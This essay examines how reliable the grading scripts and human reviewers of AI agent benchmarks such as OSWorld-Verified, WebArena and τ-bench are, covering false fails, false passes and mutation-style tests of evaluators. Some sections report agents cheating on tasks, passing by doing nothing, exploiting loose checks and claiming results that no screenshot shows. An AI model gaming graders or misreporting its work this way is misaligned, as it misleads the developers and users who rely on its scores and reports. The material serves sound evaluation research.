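Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked every run in a set instead of a sample because they needed accurate labels to test their own model judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 361 tasks in OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 50 steps, and the scripts passed 55.9% of its runs. Cui and colleagues first reviewed the runs that the scripts had passed and found no false passes. Two researchers who work on such agents then reviewed the failures. One found 37 false fails and the other 35, with 34 in common. Where the two disagreed, the script's verdict stood.

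The study does not give the number of failed runs, but its success rate implies that the scripts passed about 202 runs and failed about 159. The 34 shared false fails are therefore 21% of the failures and 14% of the roughly 236 runs that actually succeeded. Correcting them raises the agent's score from 55.9% to about 65%. The precision and recall that Cui and colleagues report for the model judges they tested on this agent also imply about 236 true successes.

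Three of the rejected runs give an idea of what the annotators accepted:

- A user wanted Chrome's language changed to Korean. The agent did it with shell commands instead of the settings menu, and the script failed it.
- A task asked for the name of the mountain in a photo as the new file name. The agent wrote "Mount Huashan.jpg", while the script's list had "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg".
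- A user wanted another column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only in column C.

The evaluator was clearly wrong to fail the mountain case. The column case is more doubtful, because many users would be annoyed by an empty column in the middle of their table. Cui and colleagues attribute it to an ambiguous instruction, but a stricter annotator would have left it as a failure.

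On the same benchmark, Dong and colleagues found false fails in 8 of 57 failures, or 14%. Cui's 21% should be compared with this 14%, not the 17.5% in the table, because Cui and colleagues had no separate label for broken tasks. If an agent could not finish an impossible task, the run stayed a failure. Chance alone could account for the remaining gap, since the interval for 8 out of 57 is about 7% to 25%. The annotators may also have differed in strictness, as the column example suggests. Cui and colleagues had some reason to be generous, because scripts that wrongly reject good runs make an accurate judge look imprecise. But their rule for disagreements lowered the count. If one annotator's judgement had been enough, they would have counted 38 false fails, or 24% of the failures.

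The agents were different too, and this would matter even if the scripts and the annotators had been identical.

### Why better agents have more wrong failures

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share $p$ of its runs, and the script rejects a share $f$ of those successes. Suppose also that there are no false passes. Then the failure verdicts consist of two groups. A share $1-p$ of all runs are genuine failures, and a share $pf$ are successes that the script rejected. The share of failure verdicts that are wrong is

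$$W = \frac{pf}{(1-p) + pf}$$

With a false-fail rate of 5%, this gives:

| True success rate | Reported score | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31.0% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 48.7% |

The script is equally reliable in every row. A weak agent produces few successes for it to reject and many real failures, so almost every failure verdict is right. When a strong agent produces many successes and few real failures, wrongly rejected successes make up a large share of the failure verdicts. An audit that finds only 1% of a weak agent's failure verdicts wrong therefore doesn't show that the script's failure verdicts will be reliable for a strong agent.

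The study by Cui and colleagues also tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker model, which passed only 22.4% of the same tasks, or about 81 passes and 280 failures. The study does not report how many of those failures were false, but the judges' accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. They imply between 102 and 111 true successes, depending on the judge. (They should all imply the same number, so the published figures must contain some inconsistency.) That leaves 21 to 30 false fails, which is 8% to 11% of this agent's failures, compared with 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit of failures would therefore have made the scripts look more reliable on the weaker agent, even though they rejected 21% to 27% of its successful runs, compared with 14% for the stronger model.

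The formula also works backwards. Anyone who knows the reported score $s$ and has audited the failures can recover the false-fail rate:

$$f = \frac{W(1-s)}{s + W(1-s)}$$

Calculating a false-fail rate requires a score from the same agents whose failures were audited. Dong and colleagues' 10.7% pools many agents and five benchmarks, so it cannot be converted into a false-fail rate, and adding 10.7 points to any agent's score would be a mistake.

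### Wrong verdicts that changed a comparison

Scripts that reject good work from some agents more often than from others can change the agents' ranking as well as lower their scores. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, report a case where the rate differed. They ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks, and had people review every failed run. All four used a memory aid that kept a running record of what each action had achieved, and two also gave the agent a written guide to the usual procedure for the task. The step limit was either 15 or 25.

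The reviewers changed a failure to a success only if the state of the site, the screenshots or the final answer showed that the agent had met the requirements. They did not count the agent's own assessment that it had finished as evidence.

| Configuration | Step limit | Passed by script | Successes after review | Failures that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory aid | 15 | 49 | 58 | 9 of 116 (7.8%) |
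| Memory aid and guide | 15 | 49 | 61 | 12 of 116 (10.3%) |
| Memory aid | 25 | 43 | 57 | 14 of 122 (11.5%) |
| Memory aid and guide | 25 | 51 | 63 | 12 of 114 (10.5%) |

Of the 468 failure verdicts, 47 (10%) were wrong. Correcting them raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Depending on the configuration, the evaluator had originally failed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the runs that truly succeeded. Typical causes were right answers in a format the script did not accept, and changes to a site that the final check missed. Sometimes the agent reached a valid result and then ended the run in a way the script could not handle.

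By the script's count, giving the agent with only the memory aid ten more steps lowered its successes from 49 to 43. A developer might conclude that the extra steps led the agent to stray from the task and undo its own work. After review the counts are 58 and 57, so the drop almost disappears. Review had a smaller, opposite effect on the results for the guide. At 15 steps the guide brought no benefit by the script's count, but the reviewers counted three more successes with it. That difference and the six-task difference at 25 steps are well within what chance would produce, so the guide may do nothing. But developers often make decisions based on differences of this size, and here the script's errors were as large as the effects the experiment was meant to detect.

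### What the repairs changed

Benchmark maintainers have responded to such findings by repairing the tasks and scripts. XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in April 2024. Fifteen months later it had still received about 300 reports of problems, and a team of about ten people worked on them for roughly two months. The lab concluded that reliable grading takes more labour than it had imagined.

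Many of the repairs to OSWorld-Verified made checks more tolerant. One instruction asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the blank line between them, while selecting them one at a time does not, and the new script accepts either result. Another task asks the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the second header row, so the script now compares the result with every reasonable version. Spreadsheet checks no longer penalise a missing dollar sign. A few tasks were marked as impossible until an agent completed them, for example by installing an extension to change the background of a code editor.

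Some tasks were themselves broken. Websites had changed their layouts, blocked automated visitors or run out of bookable dates, and XLANG Lab replaced some of these sites with equivalents. It also found tasks that broke before the agent's first move. In one, the setup opens a document and presses the down key eight times to place the cursor. If the word processor is still loading, the cursor ends up in the wrong place, so "where my cursor is" no longer refers to the position the script expects.

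The new scores don't show how much this improved the verdicts, because XLANG Lab ran the agents again on the new version and the scores also reflect changes in the agents and the machines. Most of the reports came from companies whose own agents the benchmark ranks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. These companies notice a false fail quickly because it lowers their scores. They have less reason to look for false passes, so I expect the repairs to lean towards leniency.

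Epoch AI reviewed the tasks after these repairs, so its estimate of serious errors in about 10% of tasks applies to the repaired version. One of its two reviewers went through every task, the other gave a second opinion on a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often they agreed. One task has a wrong reference answer, a median price of 24.93 where Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Another refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. In a third, the user says the browser keeps opening an unwanted site and asks "What should I do?", but the script fails an agent that answers the question instead of changing the settings.

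Epoch AI's 10% is a share of tasks, which doesn't translate directly into a share of wrong verdicts. A lax check produces a false pass only if an agent does the task badly, and an agent can guess the intended meaning of a badly worded task. The audits by Dong and Cui examined actual verdicts on OSWorld-Verified, so the false fails they found remained after the benchmark's major repair.

Repairs also make old and new scores hard to compare. XLANG Lab writes that it mostly changed the scripts and left the instructions alone where it could. Epoch AI writes that the July 2025 release changed most of the instructions, and it counted changes to about another 10% of them afterwards. Either way, part of any rise in scores across that period may come from changes to the benchmark. About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites. One of them asks for the cheapest hotel in New York, and its script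 looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so if the site were redesigned, the script would fail every agent.

The repair of WebArena also replaced the grading method. The 2025 paper *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks, which led to clearer instructions and corrected evaluators. Agents now return a structured record with the type of operation, a status and the data, instead of a free-text answer. ServiceNow, the software company that publishes the benchmark, explains in its *WebArena-Verified* documentation that the grading script converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so that "Jan" matches "January". For actions on a site, the script reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the server, so researchers can regrade old runs without running the websites again.

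The new format also removes some false passes. Suppose the task is to find a figure in a report, and the agent opens the right report but never gives the figure. The old evaluator could pass this run because it checked only the page's address. The new one fails it because the agent has to declare that it retrieved something and supply the data.

Some of the repairs give agents more detail about what to return. One original task asks for the "full address" of every international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls, and agents disagreed about what a full address contains. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* describes a fix that asks for the name, state and postcode in separate fields. The old answer ServiceNow quotes lists only the airport at Buffalo, while the new structured answer lists two airports, so the old answer may have been incomplete as well as awkwardly formatted.

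*WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives on one baseline agent. The repair removed a large number of them if that figure means percentage points, but left most of them in place if it is a relative reduction. Other teams have also corrected WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents an agent for web, desktop and mobile tasks, corrected 71 tasks with wrong labels and changed how answers are graded. Its method is stricter on the 176 tasks where an answer had only needed to contain certain strings, and more tolerant of harmless variations on the 45 tasks that had required an exact match. Each correction is reasonable, but scores on different teams' repaired versions of WebArena are not quite comparable.

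### When a benchmark is nearly saturated

Scores on OSWorld-Verified are now so high that faulty tasks could account for most of the remaining failures. On the leaderboard that Yutori reproduces, Claude Fable 5 scores 86.0%, and the top system scores 90.2%, failing about 35 of 361 tasks. Epoch AI's figure of 10% of tasks with serious errors would be about 36 tasks. These may not be the ones the top system fails, and XLANG Lab may have fixed some of them since.

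False fails also make progress look slower than it is. With a false-fail rate of 5%, an agent whose true success rate rises from 90% to 95% has halved its real failures, but its reported score rises from 85.5% to 90.3%, so its recorded failures fall by only a third. An agent that never makes a mistake would score 95%, and its developers could spend months investigating the other 5% without finding anything to fix.

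The scripts' false-fail rate can change, however. If it had stayed at the 14% found for Claude Sonnet 4.5, no agent could score above about 86% without false passes, and the leading system has passed that. Repairs since the audit may explain this. Newer agents may also more often produce the result the script's author intended, either because they interpret instructions better or because developers have tuned them on a public benchmark. In the last case, the score would rise but users would see no difference in the work.

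*WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduces a harder set of tasks on the same websites as WebArena, examined 684 WebArena tasks, excluding those on the map site. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed 229 of them. The review found that 134 of these were faulty, 75 because of errors or ambiguity in the task and 59 because of the evaluation. That is 58.5% of the shared failures and about a fifth of all 684 tasks, and *WebChoreArena* estimates that scores would stall at around 80%. People introducing a new benchmark have an incentive to find the old one exhausted. A high percentage of faulty tasks is also expected among those that all three agents failed, because at least one capable agent will solve most tasks that are hard but sound.

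A complete audit takes less work as agents improve. At a 20% success rate on 361 tasks, someone would have to review 289 failures. At 90%, there would be about 36, which one person could probably review in a few days.

### Passed runs and longer tasks

Reviewing only the failed runs can raise an agent's score but never lower it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 runs, and the evaluator wrongly fails 6 of those successes and wrongly passes 6 of the other 40 runs. The errors cancel out, so the reported score of 60% is correct. An auditor who reviews only the failures finds the 6 wrongly failed runs and raises the score to 66%, which is too high.

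Dong and colleagues and Gan and colleagues reviewed no passed runs, so their audits cannot show how often an evaluator passes a run that should have failed. Some checks are lax enough to allow it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes VisualWebArena tasks that send the agent to a particular page containing a picture of some object, but the original evaluator accepted any page with a matching image. Cui and colleagues reviewed the passed runs and found nothing wrong with them. With about 202 passed runs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, up to about 2% of passes could still be false, assuming that the annotators would have noticed a bad one.

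These audits also cover mostly short tasks. According to Epoch AI, most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions, and only 5% need more than 50. Gan and colleagues stopped their agents after at most 25 steps. These results therefore don't establish a false-fail rate for a 300-step task. The extra checkpoints on long tasks raise that rate, but agents also succeed less often, which lowers the share of fail verdicts that are wrong.

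In the earlier illustration for OSWorld 2.0, the scripts fail 24% of perfect runs. At that rate, about 8% of the failure verdicts would be wrong for the agent that completed 20.6% of tasks at launch, and about 25% would be wrong for Claude Opus 5, which scored 44.33% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. An audit of the launch results could therefore have found the scripts acceptable, even though the same scripts would be a serious problem a few months later.

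The closest evidence on longer professional work comes from testing the evaluators directly. *Veritas* (2026) examined the evaluators for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written tasks in professional software. An AI model read each evaluator's code and wrote results intended to expose its faults, and a fault counted only if running the evaluator confirmed it. In 27 of the 82 tasks, the evaluator accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. The count combines both kinds of error, and because the results were written to expose faults, it doesn't measure how often real agents would run into them.

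## Tests of whether rule-based evaluators accept bad work

Reviewing passed runs can reveal only the bad work that agents happened to produce. A more direct test is to deliberately damage a correct result in a known way and check whether the evaluator lowers the score. Software engineers call this mutation testing. XLANG Lab's search for unearned credit in OSWorld 2.0 had the same purpose.

To test an evaluator that grades expense claims, the tester might submit an empty form, a claim with one of its five lines missing, and a claim with two digits of the total swapped. None of these should get full marks. The tester should also submit a correct claim with a harmless change, such as receipts in a different order, which should pass. Otherwise an evaluator that rejects everything except one exact file would get a perfect score on the test.

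Many developers rely on a weaker test. They run the evaluator on the reference answer and confirm that it gets full marks. This catches crashes, wrong file paths and some checks that are too strict. But a one-line script that always returns 1 would also pass, because the test includes no wrong answers.

### Scale AI's corruption test

Shi and colleagues ran the stronger test on scripts from their own company, Scale AI. The scripts graded tasks from the company's training data for office work, in fields such as finance, law and engineering. Coding models had written 603 of these scripts, and all 603 gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, the team then changed the most important number in the finished document, an error that would make the document useless in practice.

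None of the 38 scripts failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks because they either did not check the number or checked it too loosely. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by between 0.4% and 10.7%, because the check that failed carried little weight. Under binary completion, those 13 documents would have counted as incomplete, and the scripts would have accepted the error on 25 tasks (66%) instead of all 38.

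The test shows that a script can give the reference answer full marks and still miss the worst error in a document. It does not show how often hand-written benchmark scripts make this mistake, because models wrote these scripts, the tasks were Scale AI's own, and the post does not explain how the team chose the 38.

The post also reports that Scale AI's scripts agreed with its model judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. This is no evidence against false passes, because a script that passed everything would agree on 100% of those items. Shi and colleagues warn that weak checks can give a score above 80% to a blank template or an unedited copy of the original file. Their remedy is to run each new check on a defective document before using it and confirm that the score drops.

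### Weighted averages and required checks

Suppose an agent has to write a memo asking a company's board to approve a $4.2 million loan. The evaluator has 25 checks, each worth 4% of the score. One compares the loan amount with the correct figure, and the rest cover supporting figures, headings, charts and the file format.

One agent's memo is perfect except that it asks for the wrong amount, $2.4 million. It fails one check and scores 0.96. Another agent's memo has the right amount but lacks two headings, and it scores 0.92. The evaluator therefore gives a higher score to a memo that would have the board borrow the wrong amount than to one that needs a minute of editing.

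A required check, which Shi and colleagues call a hard gate, prevents this. Write $g$ for the result of the required checks, which is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The score becomes

$$s = g \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i$$

The memo with the wrong amount now scores 0, and the one without the headings keeps its 0.92.

Required checks make false fails more damaging. If the script accepts "4,200,000" but rejects "4.2 million", a good memo loses all its points instead of 4. Errors also compound across required checks, as they do under binary completion. At a 1% error rate per check, three required checks would fail 3% of perfect memos, and requiring all 25 would fail 22%. It makes sense to require only the few facts that would ruin the document if wrong, and to test those checks the hardest. Making checks required would not have helped with the 25 scripts that missed the altered number, because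 a required check can only penalize errors the script detects.

Repeated checks can distort a weighted average as well. One of Scale AI's tasks required a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck based on the same data. The evaluator scored the same figures in all three, so one correct answer earned credit several times. The team now merges such checks and recalculates the results from the submitted work, using the reference file only as a secondary check.

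### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Established benchmarks also accept bad work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, surveyed 17 popular benchmarks for AI agents and turned the problems they found into a checklist. It separates two conditions that a sound benchmark has to meet:

- **Task validity** means that an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. A broken task violates this condition, and so does a shortcut that makes the ability unnecessary.
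- **Outcome validity** means that the evaluator gives a pass if and only if the agent did the task. False fails and false passes violate this condition.

If OSWorld is meant to measure skill with a graphical interface, its tasks that need only a terminal can have poor task validity even when their outcome validity is perfect.

The checklist has three requirements for evaluators that compare final states. The expected result should include every acceptable outcome. The evaluator should also check things the agent was not supposed to change, so that a script could catch a stray email sent during an expense claim. Finally, the target state should be complex enough that an agent cannot reach it by a trivial or random change.

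τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service for an airline and a shop, failed the last requirement. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so the evaluator checked for an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing at all therefore passed all of these tasks and scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The final state was right in each case, but it could not distinguish a refusal from silence.

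Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks in detail and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. They estimated that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because its evaluators ignored irrelevant extra text in an answer. OSWorld understated performance because changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. This lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks.

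The repairs to WebArena and OSWorld have since fixed some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. The checklist has also influenced newer benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning research, goes through the checklist's requirements and names the lack of a human baseline as its main gap.

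On some τ-bench tasks, an agent that does nothing still gets full marks, even though the benchmark's maintainers published a release in March 2026 that included work on task quality. *Veritas* found 23 such airline tasks in the current version, τ²-bench.

Expert reviewers miss lax checks in other fields too. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 selected tasks (5.2%) had tests that accepted wrong fixes. Zhu and colleagues report that these tests made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

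### How *Veritas* tests official evaluators

*Veritas* is a system that writes evaluators automatically. To measure how good these evaluators are, its developers, most of them at ByteDance, needed runs with trustworthy verdicts. The benchmarks' official evaluators can be wrong, so the developers built sets of attempts, or candidates, for each task and tested the official evaluators first.

On τ²-bench, they generated these candidates from the reference solution. The full solution has to pass, and an empty run has to fail. A near-miss, which leaves out one step or changes one value slightly, also has to fail. An equivalent, which adds a harmless extra step such as looking up a record, has to pass. The team accepted an official evaluator's verdicts as labels only after up to five checks:

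1. The evaluator accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out a script that always gives the same verdict.
3. If the team deletes one check from the evaluator, the verdict on some candidate changes. This shows that the candidates are varied enough to reveal a missing check.
4. Whenever a verdict contradicts the intended label, a person decides whether the candidate or the evaluator is at fault.
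5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The team applied all five to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, and the first, second and fourth to two benchmarks of work in a command-line terminal, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science. It also audited other benchmarks with similar methods. These are the faults that it confirmed by running official scripts:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Fault |
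|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 (33%) | Accepts wrong work or rejects correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 57 (39%) | Accepts a near-miss, or cannot tell an empty run from a correct one by the database |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 (34%) | Gives full marks to a correct program change with one part removed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 (18%) | Accepts a defective output |
| TB-Science | 39 | 3 (8%) | Accepts a defective output |

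The percentages are not comparable across rows because some tests were harsher than others. The bad work for Agents' Last Exam targeted each script's weak points. The bad work for the terminal benchmarks contained generic errors, such as a number multiplied by 1.1 or a file cut short, which are less likely to hit a weak point.

Of the 57 faulty tasks on τ²-bench, 33 have evaluators that correctly rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, so testing with only empty runs would not have revealed their faults. These evaluators rejected 53% of the near-misses on average, so an agent that skipped one required step would have passed about half the time.

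Terminal-Bench's official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered candidates, but a check by hand found that only ten of the 44 were wrong. The other 34 still met every requirement, often because the change had removed something with no effect on the result. If the 89 rejected candidates were all wrong, the tests accepted about 10% of the wrong work. The same calculation for TB-Science gives about 5%. An automatic corruption test without this review would have put Terminal-Bench's false-pass rate at 33% and greatly overstated TB-Science's as well.

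Agents' Last Exam is the closest of these benchmarks to long computer-use tasks, and the faults in its evaluators mostly led them to accept bad work. In a task on processing transaction data, the evaluator compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". Another evaluator accepts a medical survival analysis that uses random numbers in place of the survival times. One evaluator makes the opposite error, giving 0 to answers that use the standard syntax for a job-scheduling program.

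The count of 27 faulty tasks on this benchmark is probably too low. The AI model that read the scripts reported 723 suspected faults, and a second model failed to refute 158 of them. The team tested 70 by running the script, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks on the team's machines. If the untested suspicions are also right, 62 of the 82 evaluators have a fault. Of the 158 suspected faults, 91 involved checks that were too lenient and 29 involved checks that were too strict.

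### Evaluators that AI models write

With labels from the certified tasks, the *Veritas* team could measure the evaluators that its system writes. The system sees the task and the starting environment, but no reference solution and none of the attempts it will have to grade. It gives a coding agent a list of the evidence the finished script will receive, a library of rules that a task may leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. The comparison used the same model, GLM-5.2, in seven standard harnesses that lacked these additions. The table shows Cohen's kappa against the official verdicts, with a missing verdict counted as wrong:

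| Benchmark | Veritas | Best standard harness | Worst standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.20 |

The harness clearly matters, since scores with the same model varied widely between the best and worst harnesses. *Veritas*'s lead of 0.03 to 0.08 over the best standard harness is less certain, because two runs of one standard harness on τ²-bench differed by 0.083. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's harness did better than *Veritas* on all three benchmarks that the team could compare.

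One of the banking tasks in τ²-bench shows how a generated script can be too lenient. The agent has to verify a customer's identity and record the verification before it handles her application for a new card. The team removed the recording step from one candidate run. A script from a standard harness still accepted the run because the customer had stated her date of birth in the conversation. The script from *Veritas* rejected it because it found no record of the verification in the database. Under its instructions, the conversation may not override the database on a question the database can settle.

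But the generated scripts were more often too strict than too lenient. On Terminal-Bench, the *Veritas* scripts rejected 97% of empty runs and 89% of the cut or corrupted candidates that the official tests reject, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct and should all pass.

Scale AI's generated scripts tended to be too lenient and those in *Veritas* too strict, although coding models wrote both sets. This is probably because all of Scale AI's scripts had passed the reference test, which removes scripts that reject the reference answer but leaves lenient ones in place. *Veritas* had no reference answer to test against, so its overly strict scripts stayed in. Neither result shows how model-written scripts would perform if developers tested each one on correct and damaged work and repaired it before use.

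### Differences between agents

Agents can pass a task without doing the work, and NIST, the US standards institute, says researchers have long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks. The rate varies widely by model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

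*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between these rates mean little. But the gap between under 1% and over 60% is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan also counts some conduct that oversteps the agent's authority without fooling a grader, so these are not false-pass rates.

A script's false-pass rate therefore depends partly on which agent it grades. Suppose the same script grades two agents that each truly complete half of their tasks. The first agent cheats on 1% of the tasks it cannot do, the second cheats on 50%, and the script passes half of the cheated attempts. The first agent's reported score would be 50.25% and the second's would be 62.5%.

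### Why an audit of real runs found no false passes

Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found no false passes on OSWorld-Verified, where they judged that about 125 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 361 runs had failed. If the reviewers missed nothing, the scripts' false-pass rate for this agent is probably below 3%. That seems hard to reconcile with benchmarks on which a third of the evaluators have a confirmed fault.

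A constructed test checks whether an evaluator would accept a piece of bad work, whereas an audit checks whether an agent actually submitted such work. A constructed test would count OSWorld's zoom task as faulty because it has no lower limit. But hardly any agent would zoom out to 10% when a user asks to zoom out a little, so the fault may never affect a score.

The tasks also differ. Most OSWorld tasks have one main result, so an agent that gets it wrong usually fails. A financial report has dozens of figures, and its evaluator may check only some of them or give each a small weight, so a serious error can more easily go unnoticed. The scripts' histories also matter, because people wrote and repeatedly repaired the OSWorld scripts, while nobody had tested Scale AI's scripts on damaged work before the experiment.

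Reviewers can miss false passes too, particularly when an error is a single digit in a long document or never appears on screen. This is less of a worry for short tasks, where a reviewer can compare one result with one request. The finding also covers only one agent, and a model that cheats more often might have produced false passes with the same scripts. If developers use the scores to train an agent, training can reward whatever the script wrongly accepts and make it more common.

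False passes add the most points to the scores of weak agents, whereas false fails take the most from strong ones. Suppose a script passes 5% of failed runs and never rejects good work. An agent that truly succeeds on 90% of tasks gets a reported score of 90.5%, and nearly all of its passes are real. An agent that succeeds on 20% gets 24%, and one in six of its passes is false. Finding no false passes for an agent that succeeded on about 65% of short tasks is therefore little reassurance about long tasks, where most runs still fail and each result has more parts to check.

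## How well human graders agree and what they miss

Most of the audits described so far treat the human reviewer's verdict as correct. If the reviewer overlooks an agent's mistake in a run the script failed, the audit wrongly records a false fail, and the script looks too strict. For example, a reviewer who checks 100 correctly failed runs and overlooks the fault in five will report five false fails. If the reviewer overlooks a mistake in a run the script passed, the audit misses a false pass, and the script looks more reliable than it is.

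### Why graders disagree

Two people grading the same run can disagree because one missed some evidence, they interpreted the instruction differently, or the answer depends on something no screenshot shows.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues describe a case of missed evidence. A user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the right filters and sorted by price, and an annotator was inclined to accept its choice. But a cheaper car was visible in a screenshot of the filtered results, so anyone can settle the matter by checking that screenshot again.

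Graders sometimes disagree about what the user wanted, and looking again doesn't resolve that. If someone asks for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent books it through OpenTable, some graders will accept the booking and others won't. Rosset and colleagues would accept it, because they assume the user mainly wanted a table. Graders also differ on how much proof an answer needs. In one case from *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests whether agents base their answers on evidence, a human annotator accepted an answer based on search results, while two model judges required the city's own alerts page. Differences in strictness may also partly explain why annotators in the audit by Dong and colleagues called anywhere from 7.7% to 20.2% of the same verdicts wrong.

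The wrong currency in the collapsed panel of the expense form is an example of hidden state. Two people who watch the same recording will both miss it and agree that the expense claim is correct, so good agreement between graders does not show that the recording contained everything they needed. When the screenshots were not enough, the annotators for *AgentRewardBench* could open the website itself, while Dong and colleagues labelled such runs "unclear".

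### How often graders agree

In *AgentRewardBench*, six experts on web agents labelled 1,302 runs, and a second annotator also labelled one agent's runs on WebArena. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 phone runs, with two to four people labelling each run. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers long desktop workflows across several applications. Its ten annotators marked every rubric item and cited the steps that supported each mark, and a second person independently labelled 30% of the runs. The last row of the table comes from the web runs in Rosset and colleagues' experiment on human grading.

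| Study | Runs with more than one annotator | Same verdict on success | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | One agent's WebArena runs | 89.3% | not given |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 931 phone runs | 88.4% | not given |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 30% of the runs of three agents | 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% | 0.88, 0.77 and 0.86 |
| Rosset and colleagues | 103 web runs | 79.6% | 0.57 |

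The agent with 98.6% agreement has a lower kappa than the one with 97.7%, probably because fewer of its runs succeeded and chance agreement was higher.

These figures give a rough idea of how accurate a single label is. Suppose two annotators are each right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

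If annotators make mistakes independently, an agreement rate of 79.6% implies that each is right about 88% of the time, and a rate of 89.3% implies about 94%. A perfect automatic grader would then match a single annotator on only about 88% or 94% of runs. Assuming independence can overstate the annotators' accuracy, because annotators who make the same mistake also agree.

### Verdicts before and after seeing a model judge

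Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested how people's verdicts change when they see a model's reasoning. At least two annotators judged each of 106 runs on live websites by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. They first practised on ten runs with reference labels. In the first stage, they saw the task, the recording and a list of criteria without scores. In the second, they saw the verdict and scores of the Universal Verifier, the model judge the paper presents, and said whether they agreed.

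The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 from success to failure and three from failure to success. All but one of the changes made the verdict agree with the judge's.

| Agreement between annotators | Before seeing the judge | After seeing the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome verdict | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa on outcome | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Same process verdict | 72.8% | 72.8% |
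| Kappa on process | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The annotators agreed on outcomes slightly more often in the second stage, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell. The published figures imply that the share of runs an annotator called successful dropped from about 39% to about 25%, which raises chance agreement from about 53% to about 63%. The fall in kappa therefore does not mean that the second stage confused the annotators.

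One reading of the experiment is that people had missed failures and the judge's output alerted them. One annotator's written comments support this. Besides the Porsche example, they describe a request for a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, where the agent found the names but never gave them to the user. In another run, the agent listed services at UPS pick-up points that no screenshot showed. The annotator had accepted them because they sounded plausible from background knowledge. Others can check these examples against the recordings.

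The annotators may also have deferred to the automated judge. They were shown its verdict and asked whether they agreed, and agreeing is less work than going through the recording again to defend a first impression. No control group took a second look without seeing the verdict, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the judge's reasoning from the effect of looking twice.

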